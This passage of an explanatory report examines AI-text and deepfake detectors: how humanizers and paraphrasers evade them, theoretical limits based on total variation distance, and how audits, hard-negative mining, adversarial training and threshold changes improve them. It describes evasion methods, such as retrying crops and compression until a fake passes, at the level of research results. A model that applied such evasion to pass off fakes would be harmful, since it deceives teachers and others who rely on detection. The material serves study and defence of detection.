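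No such explanation is available for WriteHuman, which evaded detection best on the leaderboard, with an average human score of 0.96 across seven detectors. Each detector must have given its texts an average of at least 0.72, even if the other six gave them a perfect 1, so none did well against it. In a 2025 test of 20 tools, Pangram reported detection above 90% for every notable humanizer it had tried, but the test did not include WriteHuman. The leaderboard uses only 33 source texts. None are human-written, so it can't show whether a detector that catches humanized text does so by flagging everything.

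Humanizers also worked against many detectors in smaller and older tests. *DAMAGE* (Masrour, Emi and Spero, 2025) studied 19 humanizers and found that many detectors failed on their output, though all three researchers worked for Pangram and were presenting their own detector. In *Evaluating the Performance of AI Text Detectors* (2025), Copyleaks scored 71% on humanized text from the chatbot DeepSeek, QuillBot 58% and GPTZero 52%. With 49 samples, the margin of error is about 14 points either way, so the gap between QuillBot and GPTZero could be due to chance.

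A humanizer may help a student avoid a flag but introduce errors, such as wrong dates, into the essay. Most of these tests don't measure such damage. Wang and colleagues checked whether numbers and names survived. WriteHuman changed or dropped at least one in 11 of the 19 texts that contained any, and Undetectable AI did so in six. Only AI systems had validated the program used for this check, and a minority of the changes it reports are probably not real. Across the 11 tools, those that evaded detection better tended to preserve less, but the relationship was too uncertain to rely on.

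The same researchers also tested a humanizer using 92 human-written passages from US government agencies. They compared each passage with an AI rewrite in stereotypical chatbot prose and with humanized versions of that rewrite. Binoculars could barely distinguish the AI rewrites from the originals, with an AUROC of 0.54, but humanizing made them easier for it to detect, raising the AUROC to 0.65. Humanizing had the opposite effect on Jev, a general-purpose model they asked who had written the text, lowering its AUROC from 0.94 to 0.86. Jev ranked the texts much better than Binoculars, but at a threshold of 0.5 it called 24% of the human originals AI.

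### Altered images

The same distinctions apply to images. Compression and resizing are fixed alterations that affect real photos as much as fakes, so a test that compresses only the fakes doesn't measure the effect on real photos. For the detector that had learned to treat JPEG compression as a sign of a real photo, such a test would show only that it misses more fakes. Compressing both kinds of image shows that it calls nearly everything real. Someone who wants a fake to pass can also try different crops, sizes and levels of compression until a detector accepts one, so error rates measured after a single kind of processing understate how often a detector misses fakes made to evade it.

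## Is there a limit that no detector can pass?

A company can update its detector after someone finds a way past it, but an update helps only if AI text still differs from human text. If a model produced every possible text exactly as often as people do, no detector could beat guessing. Otherwise, the best possible error rates depend on how much the two kinds of text overlap, which is usually measured by total variation distance (TV).

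### Total variation distance

Schnell (2026), in *Who Wrote This?*, pictures human and AI writing as two lotteries over all possible texts. The human lottery gives each text *x* a probability $P_H(x)$, and the AI lottery gives it $P_A(x)$. TV is half the sum of the differences:

$$\mathrm{TV} = \frac{1}{2}\sum_x |P_A(x) - P_H(x)| = \max_S\,\big[P_A(S) - P_H(S)\big]$$

The second expression gives the same number. For any set *S* of texts, the share of human texts that fall in *S* is subtracted from the share of AI texts that do, and TV is the largest difference that any set can give. TV is 0 if the human and AI distributions are identical and 1 if no text can come from both.

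Here is an example with only four possible texts and invented probabilities.

| Text | Human | AI | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| C | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| D | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.3 |

The differences add up to 0.8, so TV is 0.4. The best detector flags C and D, which the AI produces more often than people do. It catches 70% of AI texts and flags 30% of human ones, a gap of 0.4. Even if it knows both lotteries perfectly, it gets 30% of texts wrong, because text C is the same whether a person or the AI wrote it. With equal numbers of human and AI texts, the lowest possible error rate is ½(1 − TV).

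### The bound on AUROC

At any threshold, a detector flags some set of texts. The gap between its true positive rate (TPR) and its false positive rate (FPR) is the gap for that set, so it can't exceed TV:

$$\mathrm{TPR} \le \min(\mathrm{FPR} + \mathrm{TV},\ 1)$$

Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?*, turned this into a limit on AUROC, which is the area under a plot of TPR against FPR. The highest curve that the inequality allows starts at a TPR equal to TV, where the FPR is zero. It rises in a straight line until the TPR reaches 1, where the FPR is 1 − TV. The area above this line is a right-angled triangle with two sides of length 1 − TV, so

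$$\mathrm{AUROC} \le 1 - \frac{(1-\mathrm{TV})^2}{2} = \frac{1}{2} + \mathrm{TV} - \frac{\mathrm{TV}^2}{2}$$

| TV | AUROC, at most | TPR at 1% FPR, at most |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.68 | 21% |
| 0.5 | 0.875 | 51% |
| 0.9 | 0.995 | 91% |

The best possible detector may score well below these limits. In the four-text example, the formula gives a limit of 0.82 AUROC, but the best possible detector reaches only 0.75.

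When a detector may flag very few human texts, the share of AI texts it can catch can vary greatly even if TV stays the same. In one hypothetical case, nine in ten AI texts are unlike anything a person would write, and the tenth is indistinguishable from human writing. TV is 0.9, and a detector can catch 90% of AI texts without flagging any human text. In another, one human text in ten is indistinguishable from the chatbot's, and the other nine are unlike anything it would write. TV is again 0.9, but a detector that may flag only 1% of human texts can catch just 10% of AI texts. The theorem therefore doesn't make false accusations inevitable, though they can still happen when TV is high.

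### Does more text help?

Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023) replied in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* that detection can still be possible when the total variation distance (TV) is low for a single sentence or post, because a detector can often examine many of them. For example, someone who suspects that a Twitter account is a bot can collect hundreds of its posts.

Let TVₙ be the distance for *n* independent samples that all come from the same source, and let $\mathbf{x}$ stand for all *n* of them together. Then

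$$1-\mathrm{TV}_n = \sum_{\mathbf{x}} \min\big(P_H(\mathbf{x}),P_A(\mathbf{x})\big) \le \sum_{\mathbf{x}} \sqrt{P_H(\mathbf{x})P_A(\mathbf{x})} = \Big(\sum_{x}\sqrt{P_H(x)P_A(x)}\Big)^n \le (1-\mathrm{TV}^2)^{n/2}$$

The first sum is the overlap between the two lotteries. The next step holds because the smaller of two probabilities is never larger than the square root of their product. Probabilities of independent samples multiply, so the sum of these square roots for *n* samples is the sum for one sample raised to the power *n*. The last step uses the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality and the fact that, for one sample, the smaller probabilities add up to 1 − TV and the larger ones to 1 + TV.

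The best achievable gap between TPR and FPR is therefore at least 1 − (1 − TV²)^(n/2). For a TV of 0.2 and 100 samples, this is about 0.87, while Chakraborty and colleagues' looser formula gives 0.73. Even at the best threshold, a gap of 0.87 could leave an FPR as high as 13%. To guarantee that the false positive and false negative rates add up to less than 1%, a detector would need 226 samples.

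Evidence also builds faster for some kinds of difference between AI and human text than for others. If one AI sentence in five contains a phrase that no person would write, TV is 0.2 for one sentence and 0.89 for ten. If a sentence pattern appears in 60% of AI sentences and 40% of human ones, TV is also 0.2 for one sentence, but only 0.47 for ten.

Chakraborty and colleagues' experiments generally fit the theory, since several detectors improved from little better than chance to an AUROC of about 0.9 as the texts got longer. But giving a simple classifier two texts instead of one raised its AUROC from 0.73 to 0.97, which looks too good. If its scores followed normal distributions with equal spread, a second independent text should have raised it only to about 0.81. The researchers built the pairs by recombining texts from one dataset, so some texts may have appeared in both the training and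 the test pairs.

### Why sentences are not independent

Sadasivan and colleagues objected that sentences in a document are related, and that a teacher can't ask a student for a hundred essays. After one formal sentence about photosynthesis, a second one is expected, so it gives a detector less new evidence than a fresh sample would.

Chakraborty and colleagues have a second theorem for this case. They divide a document into topics and use a number ρ, from 0 for independence to 1, to measure how closely each sentence follows the average of the earlier ones. They conclude that detection is still possible with more text, but their proof works only for weak dependence. With a TV of 0.2 and ten sentences per topic, the theorem guarantees nothing at any length unless ρ is below about 0.11.

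*Robust Detection of LLM-Generated Text under Contamination* (2026) tries to handle dependence between words better than earlier work by modelling text as a Markov chain, in which the next step depends only on the current state. It proves that the influence of the starting point fades at a guaranteed rate, which is the same for every human writer in the family it considers. Averages over a long text therefore become reliable even though neighbouring words are related. The proof assumes that any state can follow any other within a fixed number of steps, which may not hold for an essay whose topic and style persist to the end.

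*AdaDetectGPT* (2025) uses a version of the central limit theorem that lets each token depend on all the earlier ones. This gives a better-founded way to choose a threshold, but no threshold can produce a gap larger than TV.

AI text that is partly human-like needs more length too. In the proof in *Advancing Machine-Generated Text Detection from an Easy to Hard Supervision Perspective* (2025), the error shrinks in proportion to

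$$\exp\left(-\frac{(1-\alpha)^2\,\mathrm{TV}^2\,n}{2}\right)$$

where α is the human-like share. If half of an AI text is human-like, it takes four times as much text to get the same guarantee.

Writing style can also limit how much longer documents help a detector. If one person in 20 writes exactly like a chatbot, more text from that person won't reveal a difference, so the total variation distance between human and AI documents can't rise above 0.95, however long the documents are.

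### Do better models come closer to human writing?

The theorem sets a limit on every detector that depends on TV, but nobody can measure TV directly. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows more than 10^1,400 possible texts of 300 tokens, and any real collection contains almost none of them.

The pessimistic argument therefore assumes that more advanced models have a smaller TV from human text. Sadasivan and colleagues supported this assumption with two experiments. In the first, they trained small networks on artificial three-token texts, for which they could calculate TV exactly, and larger networks came closer to the original. In the second, they sorted all tokens into five groups and compared sequences of groups in web text and in the output of four sizes of GPT-2. TV again fell as the models grew. But grouping tokens can hide differences but not create them, so this experiment shows only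 that larger models' output was closer to web text in a very coarse respect.

*Uncertainty in Authorship* (2025) goes further and describes detection as a transient phenomenon that will end when models come close enough to human writing. It relies on Pinsker's inequality:

$$\mathrm{TV} \le \sqrt{D/2}$$

Here *D* is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much worse the model predicts human text than a perfect predictor would. If *D* approaches zero, so does TV, but *D* adds up over the tokens of a text. A model with an average divergence of 0.001 per token would have a *D* of 0.5 for a 500-token text, which limits TV to 0.5. For 5,000 tokens, *D* would be 5, and the inequality would allow any TV up to 1. A model would therefore have to come extremely close to human writing before long documents became undetectable.

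Chatbot makers may not want their models to match human writing. Chakraborty and colleagues point out that a model meant to help people write could write better than people typically do, and its text would therefore differ from theirs.

One technical objection is that TV is already almost 1, because computers generate text with pseudorandom numbers. These numbers are computed from a starting value called a seed, and a 128-bit seed allows at most about 10^38 different answers to a prompt. That is a tiny fraction of all possible texts, so a person is very unlikely to write one of them by chance. In principle, a detector could try every seed and look for a match. Sadasivan and colleagues reply that no detector could do this in a reasonable time, and they prove that the original bound still holds, with a negligible correction, for any efficient detector.

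### What measured error rates reveal

No detector's TPR minus FPR can exceed TV, so a detector's test result estimates a lower bound on TV. In Epoch AI's June 2026 test, Pangram caught all the AI passages from basic prompts and flagged none of the human ones, so the estimated lower bound is 1. Allowing for sampling error, TV was probably at least 0.98, or about 0.95 if each human author counts as a single observation. The tested models' default output was therefore very different from the human writing in the test. These models were far more capable than GPT-2, which suggests that better models do not automatically become undetectable.

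For passages that imitated an author's style, the same calculation gives a lower estimate of 0.90, and 0.75 for the scientific passages. These figures don't show that TV fell, because a better detector might have caught the passages that Pangram missed. Even a TV of 0.75 would allow an AUROC of up to 0.97. When Huang and colleagues reset Pangram 4's threshold for mathematical proofs, the lower estimate rose from at most 0.36 to about 0.87, even though the proofs and their scores were the same.

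*Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (2025) reports the result that looks worst for detectors. They flagged 97% of the texts when a model imitated an author from instructions and examples in its prompt, but only 3% when the researchers had fine-tuned the model on that author's complete works. A 3% detection rate gives a lower estimate of at most 0.03 for the total variation distance (TV), so TV could still have almost any value.

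In the same experiment, readers with graduate training in creative writing strongly preferred the fine-tuned model's imitations to those by expert human writers, especially for fidelity to the author's style. This is evidence that the two sets of texts differed, because readers would have chosen each about equally often if they were indistinguishable. But the human texts were imitations by other writers, so the model's text could still be very close to the original author's.

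### Which people count as "human"?

That example shows that TV depends on whose writing is used as the human text. Sadasivan and colleagues note that their theorem also applies to a single person or group. Suppose the TV between a chatbot's texts and a group's writing is 0.6. A detector that catches 95% of the chatbot's texts must then flag at least 35% of the group's texts, because the two rates can differ by at most 0.6.

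Schnell argues that there is no single distribution of human writing, since a schoolchild in an exam and a mathematician proving a lemma write differently. There is no single AI distribution either, because output changes with the model and the prompt. He contrasts the high false positive rates on TOEFL essays in 2023 with a study by Jiang and colleagues, who built detectors for essays from the GRE, a US graduate admissions test. These detectors separated human from ChatGPT essays almost perfectly and showed no evidence of disadvantage to non-native writers. The two findings are compatible because the studies used different detectors and populations.

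A teacher can compare an essay with the student's earlier work instead of with human writing in general. If the chatbot writes the same way for everyone, knowing each student's style can't make the best possible detector worse on average. In practice, a teacher may have too little earlier work to learn that style, and a student can give a chatbot the same work to imitate.

The limit also applies only to the evidence the detector receives. An intact watermark can bring TV close to 1, because it changes how the model writes. Schnell also suggests asking the author questions, each based on the previous answer. The same formula then applies to the whole conversation, but the teacher can pick questions that a student who wrote the essay would answer differently from one who didn't. For example, the teacher could ask why the essay uses a particular example.

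## How do audits lead to better detectors?

Many of the failures that auditors find can be fixed. The threshold may be wrong for a certain kind of text, or the training data may contain too few examples of it. A maker who learns where a detector fails can look for the cause and change the training data, the model, the threshold or the advertised uses. The maker then has to test the result on new material. These changes can't make a detector more accurate than the overlap between human and AI writing allows.

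### From a failure to its cause

Ozaman's work on Kazakh is a rare public example of most of this sequence. His own detector wrongly flagged 7.6% of human passages at the default threshold, but 24.4% after he cut them to their first 50 words. He found a likely cause in the training data, where 18.5% of the AI passages he had generated had fewer than 120 words, compared with 0.5% of the human ones. The detector had probably learned to associate short passages with AI.

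Another of his results supports this explanation. The detector missed much of the text by two models built for Kazakh, so he added their output to the training data. One of them, Sherkala, usually writes very short texts. The retrained detector caught more of both models' output at a strict threshold, but at the default threshold it flagged 82.2% of the 50-word human excerpts as AI-written.

He tried two fixes for short texts. In the first, he cut many of the human training passages to the lengths of the AI passages and added short excerpts of both kinds. In the second, he set separate thresholds for short texts. The table shows the results on 50-word excerpts.

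| | Human excerpts flagged | AI excerpts caught |
|---|---|---|
| Strict threshold, set on full-length texts | 5.6% | 95.7% |
| New training data | 3.6% | 94.2% |
| Separate thresholds for short texts | 1.5% | 79.4% |
| Both repairs | 1.3% | 67.3% |

The separate thresholds removed most of the false flags, though the detector then missed a fifth of the AI excerpts. Adding the new training data, which was meant to fix the cause of the false flags, prevented only about one more among the 394 human excerpts and lowered the detection rate by another 12 percentage points.

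The results of retraining also depend partly on chance. Ozaman trained one version of the detector three times, changing only the random numbers used in training. At the strict threshold, the share of AI passages it caught ranged from 32.4% to 99.7%. He averaged the three runs, but a maker who retrains only once may see an improvement that is due to luck.

Some repairs change the detector's input rather than the detector itself. Kazakhstan is moving from the Cyrillic alphabet to a Latin one. At the strict threshold, Ozaman's detector caught none of the AI passages he had converted to the new alphabet. It caught 99% when he converted them back to Cyrillic before scoring.

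Two failures of the same detector may need different repairs. Miyachi and Uys found that BitMind's image detector caught only 41% of pictures altered with LaMa, a program that fills in part of an image. But its AUROC on them was 0.98, so a lower threshold would catch many more. A new threshold would help less with images from the generator Hourglass, because the detector often ranks real images above them. The detector probably needs to be trained on such images, but Miyachi and Uys have not yet tested this.

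### Hard-negative mining

A hard negative is a human-made item that a detector wrongly flags. Emi and Spero's 2024 report on Pangram describes searching for these items at scale and training on them. They had found that adding random training texts stopped helping after about 400,000 and accuracy stayed at or below 98% even with a million. They attribute this to most texts being so easy to classify that the detector learns almost nothing from them.

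Their method, hard-negative mining, has five steps:

1. Train a first version of the detector on about 360,000 human and AI texts.
2. Run it on the whole pool of human documents, about 24 million after setting aside 4 million for testing.
3. Pick up to 10,000 false alarms from each kind of writing.
4. Have a language model write a matching counterpart to each one.
5. Add the false alarms and their counterparts to the training data, retrain, and repeat until the detector stops improving.

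The fourth step prevents the detector from learning to treat a whole type of text as human. Suppose it wrongly flags formulaic hotel reviews written by people. If the maker added only those reviews to the training data, the detector might learn to label every such review as human and miss the AI ones. Adding an AI counterpart to each review trains the detector to tell the two apart.

These are some of the false positive rates on the documents set aside for testing.

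| | Before mining | After mining |
|---|---|---|
| Reviews | 1.81% | 0.02% |
| Wikipedia | 5.34% | 0.05% |
| Scientific papers | 1.54% | 0.04% |
| Student writing | 0.75% | 0.04% |
| Email | 6.60% | 0.00% |
| Average of all ten kinds | 2.29% | 0.02% |

At a false positive rate of 1.81%, the first version would have wrongly flagged about 270,000 of the pool's 15 million reviews. Training on up to 10,000 of these per round nearly eliminated false flags on reviews the detector had never seen, so it did more than memorise its mistakes. The detector is also unlikely to have improved merely by flagging fewer texts of every kind, because the finished version caught more than 97% of the text by every model in Emi and Spero's benchmark at a false positive rate of 1%. The fall in false flags can't rule this out by itself, because that comparison doesn't include AI texts.

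The figure for student writing, where false flags can do the most harm, is the least clear. The pool contained only 23,000 student texts, too few for mining. The table still shows a large improvement, but according to the report's text, performance on student writing did not change. The email figures also conflict, because elsewhere the report gives a false positive rate of 0.8% after mining but before any training on email.

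Independent tests by Epoch AI and by Jabarian and Imas found that Pangram rarely flags human writing. Neither test included a version of Pangram without mining, so they can't show how much of this result is due to mining. GPTZero also had no false alarms in Epoch AI's test.

The method searches only for false alarms, so it may do less to reduce the number of AI texts that the detector misses. Pangram missed about as many of Epoch AI's style imitations as GPTZero did. A detector's developer could search for missed AI texts in the same way, but would have to generate them first.

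### Adversarial training

In adversarial training, a second model generates texts meant to fool the detector, and the detector learns from them. *RADAR* (Hu, Chen and Ho, 2023) trained a detector together with a paraphraser designed to evade it.

They began with 160,000 human documents from the web and had a language model write continuations of their openings. The paraphraser rewrites each of these AI texts, and the detector estimates the probability *D* that the result is human. That probability is the paraphraser's reward, so it gradually learns to write text that the detector accepts. The detector then trains on human texts *x*ₕ, the original AI texts *x*ₘ and the paraphrased ones *x*ₚ. It tries to minimise

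$$L = -\,\mathbb{E}\log D(x_h)\;-\;\lambda\,\mathbb{E}\log\big(1-D(x_m)\big)\;-\;\lambda\,\mathbb{E}\log\big(1-D(x_p)\big)$$

The first term penalises the detector for rating human texts as likely AI, and the other two for rating AI texts as likely human. Each human text comes with two AI texts, so Hu and colleagues set λ to 0.5 to give the two classes equal weight. They then repeated the cycle until the detector stopped improving on separate texts.

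The table shows average AUROC on text by eight models. In the last column, the paraphraser is GPT-3.5, which was not used in training.

| | Unaltered AI text | Paraphrased by RADAR's own paraphraser | Paraphrased by GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| RADAR | 0.856 | 0.922 | 0.857 |
| OpenAI's GPT-2 detector | 0.900 | 0.806 | 0.627 |
| Log-rank, a likelihood method | 0.904 | 0.209 | 0.426 |

When GPT-3.5 paraphrased AI text, the likelihood method usually rated it as more human than text written by people. RADAR did as well as before, so it had learned more than the patterns of a single paraphraser. On unaltered text, RADAR did slightly worse than the other two detectors, which Hu and colleagues attribute to a trade-off between robustness and ordinary detection.

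Training a detector against a paraphraser probably reduces accuracy most at strict thresholds. The detector has to learn to flag the paraphraser's most successful texts, which resemble human writing, so it will also give high scores to some human texts with similar wording. A few such human texts hardly affect AUROC, but they matter a lot when the detector may flag only 1% of human texts, because the threshold has to be above nearly all human scores.

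The results in *Attacking Only Half the Data* fit this explanation. On unaltered text from the RAID benchmark, RADAR had the highest AUROC of the nine detectors, but at a false positive rate of 1% it caught only a third as many AI texts as Binoculars did.

That comparison doesn't prove that adversarial training was responsible. In the same test, a RoBERTa classifier trained without an adversary caught about as few AI texts as RADAR. Each detector had learned from a single model's output, which could explain both results. A better test would be to train the same detector with and without the paraphraser and compare both versions at a strict threshold, but Hu and colleagues report only AUROC.

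The trade-off isn't fixed. In the paper's tests, raising λ from 0.5 to 0.6 in one version of the detector increased AUROC from 0.906 to 0.937 on unaltered text and from 0.892 to 0.920 on paraphrased text. However, ten values of λ were tried on the same datasets used for evaluation, so part of the gain may be luck.

RADAR's training also contains paraphrased AI texts but no paraphrased human ones, so the detector may learn to treat any rewriting as a sign of AI. This could be why it flagged 37% of human texts that had been machine-translated into another language and back. Adding rewritten human texts to the training data, labelled as human, might reduce such flags. But developers would first have to decide whether those texts still count as human. Hu and colleagues, for example, label human text as AI if GPT-3.5 has paraphrased it.

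Emi and Spero criticise RADAR for needing a separate detector for each language model. Hu and colleagues' tests of RADAR partly answer this criticism. On LLaMA's text, a detector trained on Vicuna's text achieved 95% of the AUROC of one trained on LLaMA's. A detector trained on LLaMA's text did much worse on Vicuna's, achieving only 68% of the AUROC of one trained on Vicuna's. None of the eight RADAR detectors was trained on GPT-4's text, and only three had an AUROC above 0.8 on it.

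A later method, GREATER, has an adversary change the words that matter most to the detector instead of paraphrasing whole texts. *Fight Poison with Poison* (2026) notes that training the adversary and detector together usually takes more compute than ordinary training.

### Retraining on newer fakes

Some of the free detectors that did so badly on Deepfake-Eval-2024, the collection of fakes people had encountered online, improved after fine-tuning. The benchmark's makers continued training these detectors on part of the collection and tested them on the rest. Miyachi and Uys report these results in AUROC.

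| | Best free detector, as released | Best free detector after fine-tuning | Best commercial detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Video | 0.63 | 0.82 | 0.79 |
| Images | 0.56 | 0.73 | 0.90 |

Both free video results come from GenConViT, so the gain is measured on the same detector before and after fine-tuning. Fine-tuned GenConViT overtook the best commercial video detector, but the free image detectors remained far behind the commercial ones even after fine-tuning. The training and test items came from the same collection and period, so the results show that a detector can learn to recognise fakes from 2024 but do not show whether it would recognise fakes from 2025.

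BitMind tries to solve this problem by updating its detectors continually. It runs an open competition in which some participants submit AI images and videos and others submit detectors. The first group earns more when its fakes fool the current detectors. The second group competes for a prize that goes entirely to the best detector of each round, and BitMind develops the winner into its product. Detectors compete on the score

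$$s = \left(M^{1.2}\,B^{1.8}\right)^{1/3}$$

where *M* measures how well the verdicts match the labels and *B* how accurate the stated probabilities are. Because the formula multiplies the two, a detector with good verdicts but badly exaggerated probabilities gets a low score.

On a fixed set of clips from recent generators, including Sora 2 and Veo 3.1, the AUROC of BitMind's video detector rose from 0.864 in November 2025 to 0.904 in January 2026 and 0.936 in April, a slightly larger gain than the image detector's. As with the image detector, BitMind ran the test itself and had trained the later versions on media from the same generators, so the gains show how well updates catch up with known generators. BitMind has not isolated the effect of newer data, which would require retraining one design with and without it.

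An outside audit seems to have changed what BitMind reports. Rettinger and colleagues tested publicly available deepfake detectors in 2026 and found that BitMind's missed many fakes. Miyachi and Uys cite this criticism as a reason for publishing detection rates at a 1% false positive rate, including the poor one for video on Deepfake-Eval-2024. Even at the looser default threshold, the video detector caught only 224 of that benchmark's 385 fakes and wrongly flagged 59 of its 429 real clips.

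### Changing the threshold or the scope

Changing a detector's threshold is the easiest fix because it requires no retraining. *Who Writes What* (2025) reports false positive rates on RAID that show how much the threshold can matter.

| Threshold | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLTR | 100% | 99.3% | 21.0% | 0.05% |
| Fast-DetectGPT | 47.3% | 23.2% | 13.1% | 1.7% |
| RADAR | 7.5% | 3.5% | 2.2% | 1.2% |
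| LLMDet | 97.9% | 96.0% | 92.0% | 75.3% |

GLTR flags nearly every human text as AI-written at a threshold of 0.5 and almost none at 0.95. An auditor who tested it only at 0.5 might dismiss a detector whose main fault was its default threshold. LLMDet still flags three-quarters of human texts at 0.95, so a user would need an even higher threshold, at which it might catch very little AI text.

Ozaman adjusted five English-trained detectors for Kazakh, but at thresholds set to flag 1% of human passages, none caught more than 1.3% of the AI passages. The sensible change is to stop using these tools on Kazakh. According to Ozaman, Turnitin already limits its AI detection to seven languages and returns no report for others.

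Refusing to score short texts is another such limit. If a tenth of a school's human-written texts were only 50 words long, RADAR's 61% false positive rate on such texts would raise its overall rate from 1% to 7%. Refusing to score them would bring the rate back to 1% but leave all short AI texts undetected. Ozaman suggests that a detector should at least report, along with its score, the error rate for texts of the same length.

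It is easy to set different thresholds for texts of different lengths, since software can count the words. Setting them for different groups of writers is harder. A university that used a higher threshold for students who are still learning English would have to know who they are, and two students with the same score could get different verdicts. It could instead use one threshold for everyone, high enough to limit false flags in the group that gets the most, but the detector would then miss more AI text submitted by other students.

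### Audits that changed a product or a claim

GPTZero's update after the audit of the TOEFL essays is one of the clearest examples of an audit leading to a repair. In March 2023, each of the seven detectors that Liang and colleagues tested, including GPTZero, wrongly flagged at least 48% of the 91 essays. That October, GPTZero released an updated model and a blog post that responded directly to the criticism. Emi and Spero, whose company competes with GPTZero, report that the new model produced seven false positives (7.7%), of which only one was a definite flag and six were labeled "possible AI content".

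Pangram responded to the same audit by including 165,000 texts by English learners in its pool of human writing. It kept the 91 TOEFL essays out of training and flagged none of them. With so few essays, the true rate of false flags could still be about 3%, but Emi and Spero also report no false flags on 3,907 essays by school pupils learning English and a rate of 0.09% on 5,600 essays by students in Asia. These larger sets are better evidence that the change works beyond the original test, although Emi and Spero don't say whether Pangram kept these essays out of training too.

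OpenAI released a public text classifier in January 2023 and withdrew it that July. Hu and colleagues report that in the company's own test on difficult English texts, the classifier caught 26% of AI texts and wrongly flagged 9% of human ones. At those rates, if one text in ten were AI-written, only about a quarter of the texts it flagged would actually be AI-written. OpenAI had published these figures itself, so it didn't need an outside audit to discover the weakness, though public criticism may have influenced its decision to withdraw the tool.

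The US Federal Trade Commission forced Workado to change its claims about its AI Content Detector, which the company had advertised as 98% accurate. In April 2025, the commission alleged that independent testing had found the detector only 53% accurate on general-purpose text. Workado said it had developed the tool with a wide range of material, including blog posts, but the commission said the underlying model had learned to classify only academic writing. The commission's order bars the company from making accuracy claims without reliable evidence, which protects buyers even if the detector stays the same.

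In 2024, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology also launched NIST GenAI, an evaluation programme in which some teams submit generators and others submit detectors. Developers could use output from the new generators in each round to check whether fixes to their detectors work.

### Did the repair work, or did it only fit the test?

A maker who knows an audit's test items can raise a detector's score without improving the detector, even if the maker never trains it on those items. Suppose the maker builds 20 versions, each with a true false positive rate of 1%, and tries them all on the same 500 human texts. On average, a version will flag five texts. But if the versions' errors are independent, there is a 56% chance that at least one version flags no more than one text. The maker could then choose that version and report a false positive rate of 0.2% or less.

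Ozaman acknowledges a milder form of this problem. He compared several combinations of detectors on his test passages before choosing a final version, which flagged 0.9% of the human passages in the test. It flagged 1.5% of separate passages that he had used only to set thresholds, and he considers that the less biased estimate. The difference is small enough to be chance, but ruling out overfitting would require new passages.

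Updates to a detector make it harder to tell whether an audit still applies. An unannounced update may fix a failure that critics continue to cite, or introduce a new one that nobody has looked for. Companies could make retesting much easier by keeping old versions of their detectors available for a while, so that auditors could run the old and updated versions on the same new texts.

Even a well-documented improvement may not be due to the audit. GPTZero was already replacing its original method in autumn 2023, so it might have flagged fewer TOEFL essays even without Liang and colleagues' work. An auditor could measure the effect by finding failures in, say, eight genres and telling the maker about four of them, chosen at random. If the next version improved equally on all eight, the maker's general work would be the likely cause. A larger improvement on the four disclosed genres would suggest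 that the audit helped.
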